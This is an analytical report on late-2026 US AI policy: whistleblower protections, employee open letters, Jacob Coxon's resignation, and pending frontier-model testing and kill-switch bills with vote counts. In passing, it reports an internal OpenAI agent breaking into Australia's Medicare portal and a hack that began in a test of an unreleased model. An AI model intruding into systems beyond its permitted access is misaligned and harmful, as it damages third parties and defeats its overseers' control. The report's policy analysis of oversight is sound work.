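Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the government. In August 2024, Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements.

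### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. In a release titled *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said that AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements have a "chilling effect" on people who want to make disclosures to the federal government. The release links the bill to the employees' complaint, but it doesn't show that the "Right to Warn" letter persuaded him. Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws for decades and might have written a bill for AI employees anyway.

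According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could under the bill take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who faced retaliation from the company could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that employees would have six years to bring a claim.

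Double back pay may not cover what a fired researcher loses. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year, loses $2 million in unvested shares when the company fires her, and wins her case after a year. Double back pay on her salary would be $800,000, less than half the value of the shares. She would recover her full loss only if the court counted the shares as lost pay or her reinstatement restored them. The bill also doesn't offer rewards, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay people who report securities fraud.

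The bill meets part of the letter's second demand by protecting employees who go to officials or managers. It does much less for the fourth, since the recipients that LegisLetter lists do not include journalists or the public. The bill would not clearly have protected Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. Congress may have good reasons for this limit, because a newspaper might publish a jailbreak that officials could keep secret. But an employee whose warning the government ignored would still lack clear protection for going public, as the letter's signatories did in 2024.

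The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has sponsors from both parties, including the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republican Josh Hawley. Jay Obernolte co-sponsors the House version. The Senate version went to the health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to another release from Chuck Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. By June 2026, the committee had taken no recorded action.

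Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. That month, he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500, but it was still pending on 5 November.

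Broader proposals now include whistleblower provisions too. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act had them, as does the bill that Anthropic wrote and shared with members of Congress. This suggests that many people involved now accept the employees' basic complaint. Yet Grassley's more modest bill had not become law after almost 18 months, even though it requires no safety reports, sets no computing threshold and has little to do with the dispute over state safety laws.

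Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed its main protections for financial whistleblowers only after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that lawmakers already know how AI companies can silence staff and should not wait for a disaster before protecting AI whistleblowers.

### The letter for SB 1047

On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, so its employees who joined the request were contradicting their employer. Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days later.

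SB 1047's whistleblower protections returned in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built the first version of SB 53 largely around those protections and added the safety plans and incident reports later. The staff letter was not the source of the protections, because the legislature had already passed SB 1047 with them when the employees wrote it. The exit-agreement dispute and the "Right to Warn" letter came early enough to have influenced them, and at least gave Wiener recent examples to use when he argued for keeping them.

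### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest protest came in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) soon had more than 1,200 signatories. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this research.

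Some reports made the letter sound stronger than it was. In the CNN article *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The letter actually asks for the means to slow it later, as thezvi emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. People could therefore sign it even if they did not think a slowdown was necessary yet.

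The letter's request doesn't include a reporting law or tiered access either. Governments would probably need some kind of reporting to carry out the request, since they can't pace research without knowing how fast companies are moving. But a member of Congress could support the letter and still vote against a bill like FRONTIER.

It is also questionable whether the letter was dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then endorsed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Encode had earlier co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, so it had experience of turning employees' concerns into legislation.

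The endorsements did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to slow down, publish a test result or support a particular bill. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

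The main House bills of that summer predate the letter, so it did not prompt them. Nathaniel Moran introduced his incident-reporting bill in June. FRONTIER and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down advanced systems, both date from 23 July. The letter may have influenced how executives talked about the problem. Amodei called his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", but he had signed the letter himself, so the essay may have expressed a view he already held.

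### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote in a post that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The post drew more than 125 million views.

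Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Coxon had given up his equity to leave Anthropic. The company's shares start to vest after six months, and he left after four. This makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise the company's value, as people often suspect when AI employees warn of disaster.

But Coxon did not reveal a hidden incident. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what growing pressure might lead to. He wanted more coordination between companies and said a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

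His account of what insiders believe was at least partly correct. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he said current models posed no such threat. Hubinger kept his job, so Anthropic evidently tolerates some very blunt statements from its staff. But an opinion about the future is less risky for a company than evidence of a particular failure.

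WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slowdown had put pressure on lawmakers. Some proposals from that period had other causes. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act the day after the resignation, but they cited the Hugging Face hack. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence five days before the resignation.

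On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require a "kill switch" in advanced models and let the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul worried that the requirement would apply to medical software and search engines, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

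Kennedy warned that AI could improve itself beyond human control, which Coxon also feared. The overlap is weak evidence that Coxon influenced Kennedy, because Amodei had published his own warning four days earlier. Either way, the bill would not have created a reporting duty.

Former employees also testified about their concerns to the New York City Council in October, but a city council cannot impose a national reporting requirement.

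### Did staff change their companies' politics?

The best evidence that staff influenced political donations is that Greg Brockman told them he had no plans to give more to Leading the Future, although his next payment was already overdue by then. He was also giving his own money, not OpenAI's.

An effect on OpenAI's lobbying is harder to find. The company kept opposing SB 1047 after the staff letter, and it opposed SB 53 the next year. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, it called for mandatory national rules, but it is unlikely to have developed that policy in a day. The July letter had more time to influence the policy, and the signatures of two of OpenAI's most senior researchers may have given it more weight, but the Hugging Face hack also had time to influence it.

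Employees may have more influence through recruitment. A few hundred researchers with rare skills can move to a competitor, and a company that loses them may fall behind. This gives managers a reason to listen even when the law gives staff no power. Competition between companies also limits what staff can ask for, because a demand that slowed only their own company would help its competitors.

### Whose views do the letters represent?

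The signatories are a minority of staff at the companies involved. OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ thousands of people. Some who did not sign may have agreed but feared the consequences, although fear is a weaker explanation for the July letter, which Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Many may have been uninterested or thought the risks were exaggerated. Employees content with their employer's policy have little reason to write an open letter or resign in public, so the public hears more from those who are worried.

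Most employees also gain financially when their company grows, so a warning is more credible when the person making it is prepared to give something up, as Kokotajlo and Coxon were. Signing a letter is less informative when the signer's employer supports it and the signer keeps their shares. A rule that slowed every company equally might even protect the value of those shares.

Not all the signatories wanted stronger government powers. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

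## What would the pending bills require, and could they pass?

Four bills under discussion in early December 2026 would make frontier developers submit their models to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and would let officials hold back a dangerous model. None of the published summaries describes a requirement to tier access. A strong stand-alone bill is unlikely to become law before 2029. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Democrats will be 11 senators and about 31 House members short of the votes needed to override his veto. A requirement to report incidents has a better chance of passing if supporters attach it to a bill that Trump needs. Limits on chip exports may pass first.

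### What developers would have to do

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November but had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November.

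The table draws on Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the trade news site MeriTalk, Lau and colleagues, and *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). Published summaries leave some points unclear.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
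| What developers report | Incidents; safety frameworks | Unclear | Incidents, with a wider duty than in July; use of AI to build new models | Training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | The National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Can officials block a release? | Yes | Yes; every release needs approval | Yes | Yes, generally until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
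| Different access for different users | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Unclear |
| Starting date | Emergency powers almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | Unclear | Unclear | After Commerce writes regulations |

The bills differ in what happens when officials are slow. Because MONITOR requires approval, a regulator that did nothing would keep a model off the market. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and would let a developer go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.6 under that bill on 26 June, its planned release date, the NSA could have taken until 25 August. The administration's informal review took only until 8 July, but nobody outside knew when it would end.

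The NSA would check whether models can help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Trump's June order covers only hacking. The NSA would need full access to each model, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. At a Washington event in November, Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on such organisations anyway. These organisations can hire faster than an agency, but a tester without a clearance may not know which weapons information is dangerous.

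Hashim and colleagues, who favour regulation, consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills from Schiff, Trahan and Beyer's group. Unlike FRONTIER, SAFE would set binding safety standards. It would also require models to be tested before companies use them internally, a requirement that could have covered the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to outsiders, a kind of harm the main hacking statute does not cover. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in practice, ban fully automated AI research.

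If Trump signed SAFE on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin 18 months later, on 1 September 2028. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5, and at that pace it could release six more versions before the duties applied.

Safety groups had already asked the Senate for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws, in a letter published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). SAFE comes closest to these terms. FRONTIER does not meet the first because it has no binding standards. The signatories called their terms a minimum, so they may oppose a bill that requires only incident reports, even though it would be easier to pass.

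### Do any of the bills tier access?

As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of the four bills would create tiers of users. MONITOR and the American AI Security Act would provide for release approval. SAFE would provide for government testing and a power to block, and FRONTIER for disclosure, outside evaluation and the same power.

Officials could still tier access case by case. The NSA might recommend that a developer offer a model's hacking capabilities only to vetted defenders, and the developer would generally have to comply before release. Commerce did something similar in June, when it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. But a recommendation about one model would not set a general rule, so companies still wouldn't know in advance which customers they could serve.

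### Counting the votes

On 1 December, Democrats had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. The 56 include independents, such as Bernie Sanders, who sit with the Democrats. The table assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill and every member is present.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
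|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 | 25% |

The Senate is therefore the harder chamber for an override. If Democrats won all three undecided House seats, they would need only 28 House Republicans to join them.

An override needs two-thirds of the members who vote, not of the whole chamber. If 20 House Republicans stayed away and everyone else voted, the threshold would fall to 277, and Democrats would need 18 Republicans instead of 31. A Republican who liked a bill but feared Trump could therefore help it by being absent. But each Democrat who voted no would have to be replaced by another Republican, and the Democratic caucus includes both Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and members who worry about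 burdening the industry.

Trump will be president for the whole of the next Congress, so he could veto any bill it passes. In September he called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, WLRN reported. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to AP. But a veto isn't certain. Trump called off an order on AI testing in May and signed a similar one 12 days later, and the Accord he signed with six companies leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law.

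A deal with Trump would probably involve preempting state laws, since his March framework asked for a single national standard. The bills from Schiff, Trahan and Beyer's group would all keep stronger state laws in place, and many Democrats would stop supporting a bill that did not. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with other parts of the framework, such as protecting children and holding down electricity prices. A larger package would give Trump a reason to sign, but it would also have to pass through more committees.

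Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump's commerce secretary would run the new system until January 2029 and could write weak standards or approve every model. That gives Democrats another reason to insist on keeping the state laws.

### What Republicans have backed

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants AI development to slow down, thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches could win supermajorities, though he says the signs are less clear than for chip controls. The list of sponsors gives his view some support.

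| Provision | Republicans who have sponsored or backed a version |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Nathaniel Moran, Jay Obernolte, Celeste Maloy |
| A working shutdown mechanism | Nathaniel Moran, Senator John Kennedy |
| Compulsory government testing or review | Mike Lawler, Senator Josh Hawley |
| Outside checks on developers | Jay Obernolte, Celeste Maloy |
| Whistleblower protection | Senators Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley, Jay Obernolte |
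| Tighter chip exports to China | Brian Mast, Speaker Mike Johnson |

Maloy supports SAFE because she thinks companies should show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. She also wants to let Utah set its own safeguards. The White House helped stop a Utah safety bill in February, so states' rights may attract some Republicans even if a new federal regulator would not.

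Kennedy, Hawley and Grassley have each sponsored an AI safety measure. Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz have also been negotiating one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so finding four Republican senators to end debate looks possible. But these five Republicans don't want the same law. Kennedy would leave the shutdown switch to the companies, for example, while Hawley wants compulsory federal tests. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), a newspaper column from November, described Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz as still negotiating.

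Support for a provision's general idea can also hide large gaps in its text. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Homeland Security Department order a dangerous system shut down and would give developers 15 days to report incidents. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing". It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. An operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so the law might not cover a model just after its release, when officials would know least about it.

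Outside audits and disclosure may be easier to agree on. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that the large developers and safety advocates already supported them, Saxena reported. A bill limited to these measures would have a better chance in the Senate than SAFE, but it might not survive a veto either.

### Before January

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends, and on 24 November Obernolte still hoped to pass his summer legislation, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But Speaker Johnson said in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

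Democrats also have good reason to wait. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats in the current Congress, so Obernolte needs at least seven Democratic votes to end debate there. If those Democrats waited a few weeks, they could expect a bill without broad preemption, because their own party would set the agenda.

Trump would also have an advantage if a bill reached him late in the year. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns during that time, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress can't override him. A bill that reached him after about 22 December could therefore die when this Congress ends on 3 January.

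### Using bills that Trump needs

Wiblin considers the annual defence bill and government spending bills one of the main ways around Trump's opposition, because a president who vetoes one also loses things he wants. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and negotiators from both parties settle the final text.

Trump could still veto these bills. In December 2020, he vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Republicans broke with him because the bill paid for the armed forces, and they might do so again over a defence bill with an AI clause. Or they might remove the clause before the final vote. In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before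 Chinese ones, but the final text in December omitted the provision.

Incident reporting could fit into a defence bill if it covered models that threaten national security. A licensing system like MONITOR's would be much harder to include because it would need a new regulator and the agreement of several committees. Negotiators are more likely to accept a short provision that they can explain quickly.

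The January 2026 spending package allowed CAISI at most $10 million, while Obernolte's summer legislation would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Vedomosti reports. CAISI would receive the extra authorised money only if Congress also provided it in a spending bill. A larger budget would pay for testers but would not require developers to give them access.

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money for a particular purpose, such as processing licences for chip sales to China, but the ban usually lasts only as long as the spending bill. A permanent reporting duty is less suited to a spending bill, because the rules of both chambers discourage new policy there. But leaders can get around those rules, and the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks passed as part of a spending package.

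Committee investigations don't need Trump's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can demand records and call executives to testify under oath. Wiblin suggests asking the leading developers which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. The answers would give Congress some of the information a reporting law would. But a committee has to know what to ask for, and it could not have subpoenaed records of a breach that only OpenAI knew about. A company could also delay for months by refusing, since Congress would then have to ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute or go to court itself.

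### Why chip limits may move first

The House leaders of both parties, Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, support adding chip controls to the 2027 defence bill. Jeffries is set to succeed Johnson as speaker in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may act on chips before the new members arrive, but calls the scope and timing of other AI laws uncertain.

Members of Congress are considering parts of several bills, according to Lau and colleagues. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. It would also stop Chinese companies from using those chips remotely, which matters because a developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. A later administration could withdraw that rule, as the Trump administration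 did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but it would need Congress to repeal a ban passed into law.

The immediate cause of the push was a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had not known of chips reaching China through Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that members of both parties attacked him anyway.

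Export limits also have more lasting political advantages. The argument about China that opponents use against domestic rules supports export limits. The Commerce Department already has a licensing office, so Congress would not have to create a regulator or decide what counts as a safety incident. The financial cost would fall on chip sellers rather than model developers, and one developer, Anthropic, has asked for the limits. State law is hardly an issue because foreign trade is a federal matter.

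Trump could still object to the ban, since he approved the sales it would stop and intervened personally for Huang. If he vetoed the defence bill over chips, the override vote would give an early indication of how many Republicans will vote against him on AI. But the government would learn nothing from an export ban about what American developers' models do in the United States.

### Who would write the law?

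House leaders have spread the pending bills across several committees. FRONTIER's July version went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, the American AI Security Act to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence, and the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

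A new committee could employ specialists and hold hearings that span subjects now divided among several committees. It would speed up a law only if Congress also gave it the power to approve bills. Select and joint committees often lack that power, in which case the existing committees would still have to act. Setting up a new committee would also use time and political goodwill at the start of a two-year Congress, when Democrats will have the most of both.

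Meanwhile, members with their own drafts have gained influence. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking leadership post in November, and he is writing a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states go further. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Beyer and Moran also lead a new House AI caucus of more than two dozen members with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The caucus can help gather votes, but it can't approve a bill.

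Competing drafts make it easier for the industry to support the mildest one. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER's July version. Some members also have sincere objections to the stricter drafts. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Democrat Scott Peters supported the July version because it set uniform standards instead of leaving them to 50 states. Trahan's rewrite gives up much of that uniformity, and Obernolte had not joined it by early December.

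SAFE's liability rules and embedded evaluators are likely targets for amendments because they would cost developers more than incident reports would. A slightly later starting date could weaken the bill as much as losing those provisions. If Congress extended SAFE's 18-month delay to 24 months and Trump signed the bill in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in March 2029. By then a new president and a new Congress would be in office, and they could repeal those duties before any developer had complied.
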